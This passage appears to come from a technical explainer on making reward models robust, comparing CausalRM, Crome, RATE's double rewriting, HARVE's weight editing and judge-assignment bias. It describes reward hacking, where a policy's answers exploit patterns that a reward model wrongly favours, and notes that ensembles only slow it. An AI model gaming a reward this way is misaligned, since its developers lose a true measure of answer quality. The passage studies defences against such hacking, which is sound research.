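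CausalRM produced the best policy, but its lead over GoalRM, which is not designed to separate causes from correlates, was only about one point. In dialogue, a language model rated CausalRM's policy better than GoalRM's in 32 per cent of unfamiliar cases and worse in 18 per cent, with ties in the rest. CausalRM's advantage over ordinary training is much larger. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments with Crome or CausalRM.

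### Rewrites, lists and judges

Crome relies on a language model to change one quality of an answer and nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that language models often change more. For example, a model asked to make a negative film review positive may also correct typing errors. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for positive sentiment and 0.5 for correct spelling. Comparing its scores for the original and the rewrite would suggest that sentiment is worth 1.5 points.

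Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time, back to negative, and compare the two rewrites. Both now have correct spelling, so the difference is 1. This assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to that of the intended change. A rewriter that lengthens answers to make them clearer and shortens them to make them vaguer violates the first assumption, so rewriting twice would not correct the result.

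*RATE* is a method for measuring what a reward model responds to, but its findings also apply to training. Crome creates both improved and worsened answers, so a rewriting habit such as correcting spelling would appear in both preferred and rejected answers and could cancel out. Accidental changes that depend on whether the answer is being improved or worsened would not cancel out, so Crome depends on its tied pairs to correct them.

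A list of features can also be incomplete. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one that exploits one of 13 patterns, and found severe failures on particular patterns. A reward model's last layer multiplies the internal summary of an answer by a set of weights, and *HARVE* removes the part of those weights that responds to selected patterns, without retraining the model. This made the reward models more robust, but it requires examples of each pattern. Wang's penalty requires a label for each spurious feature, and Crome requires the language model to name the qualities that matter. Combining several reward models avoids the need for a list but only slows reward hacking, according to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*.

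Even with perfect rewrites and a complete list, a reward model could still be biased by who judges which answers. Suppose programmers write 90 per cent of the coding questions in a data set and prefer short answers, while students write the rest and prefer long explanations. If people judge the answers to their own questions, a reward model will learn that short answers to coding questions are better. It would then apply the programmers' preference to everyone's coding questions and serve the students badly. Rewriting the answers would not help, because the programmers would still judge most of them. Developers would need to record who made each judgement, or assign judges to questions at random.
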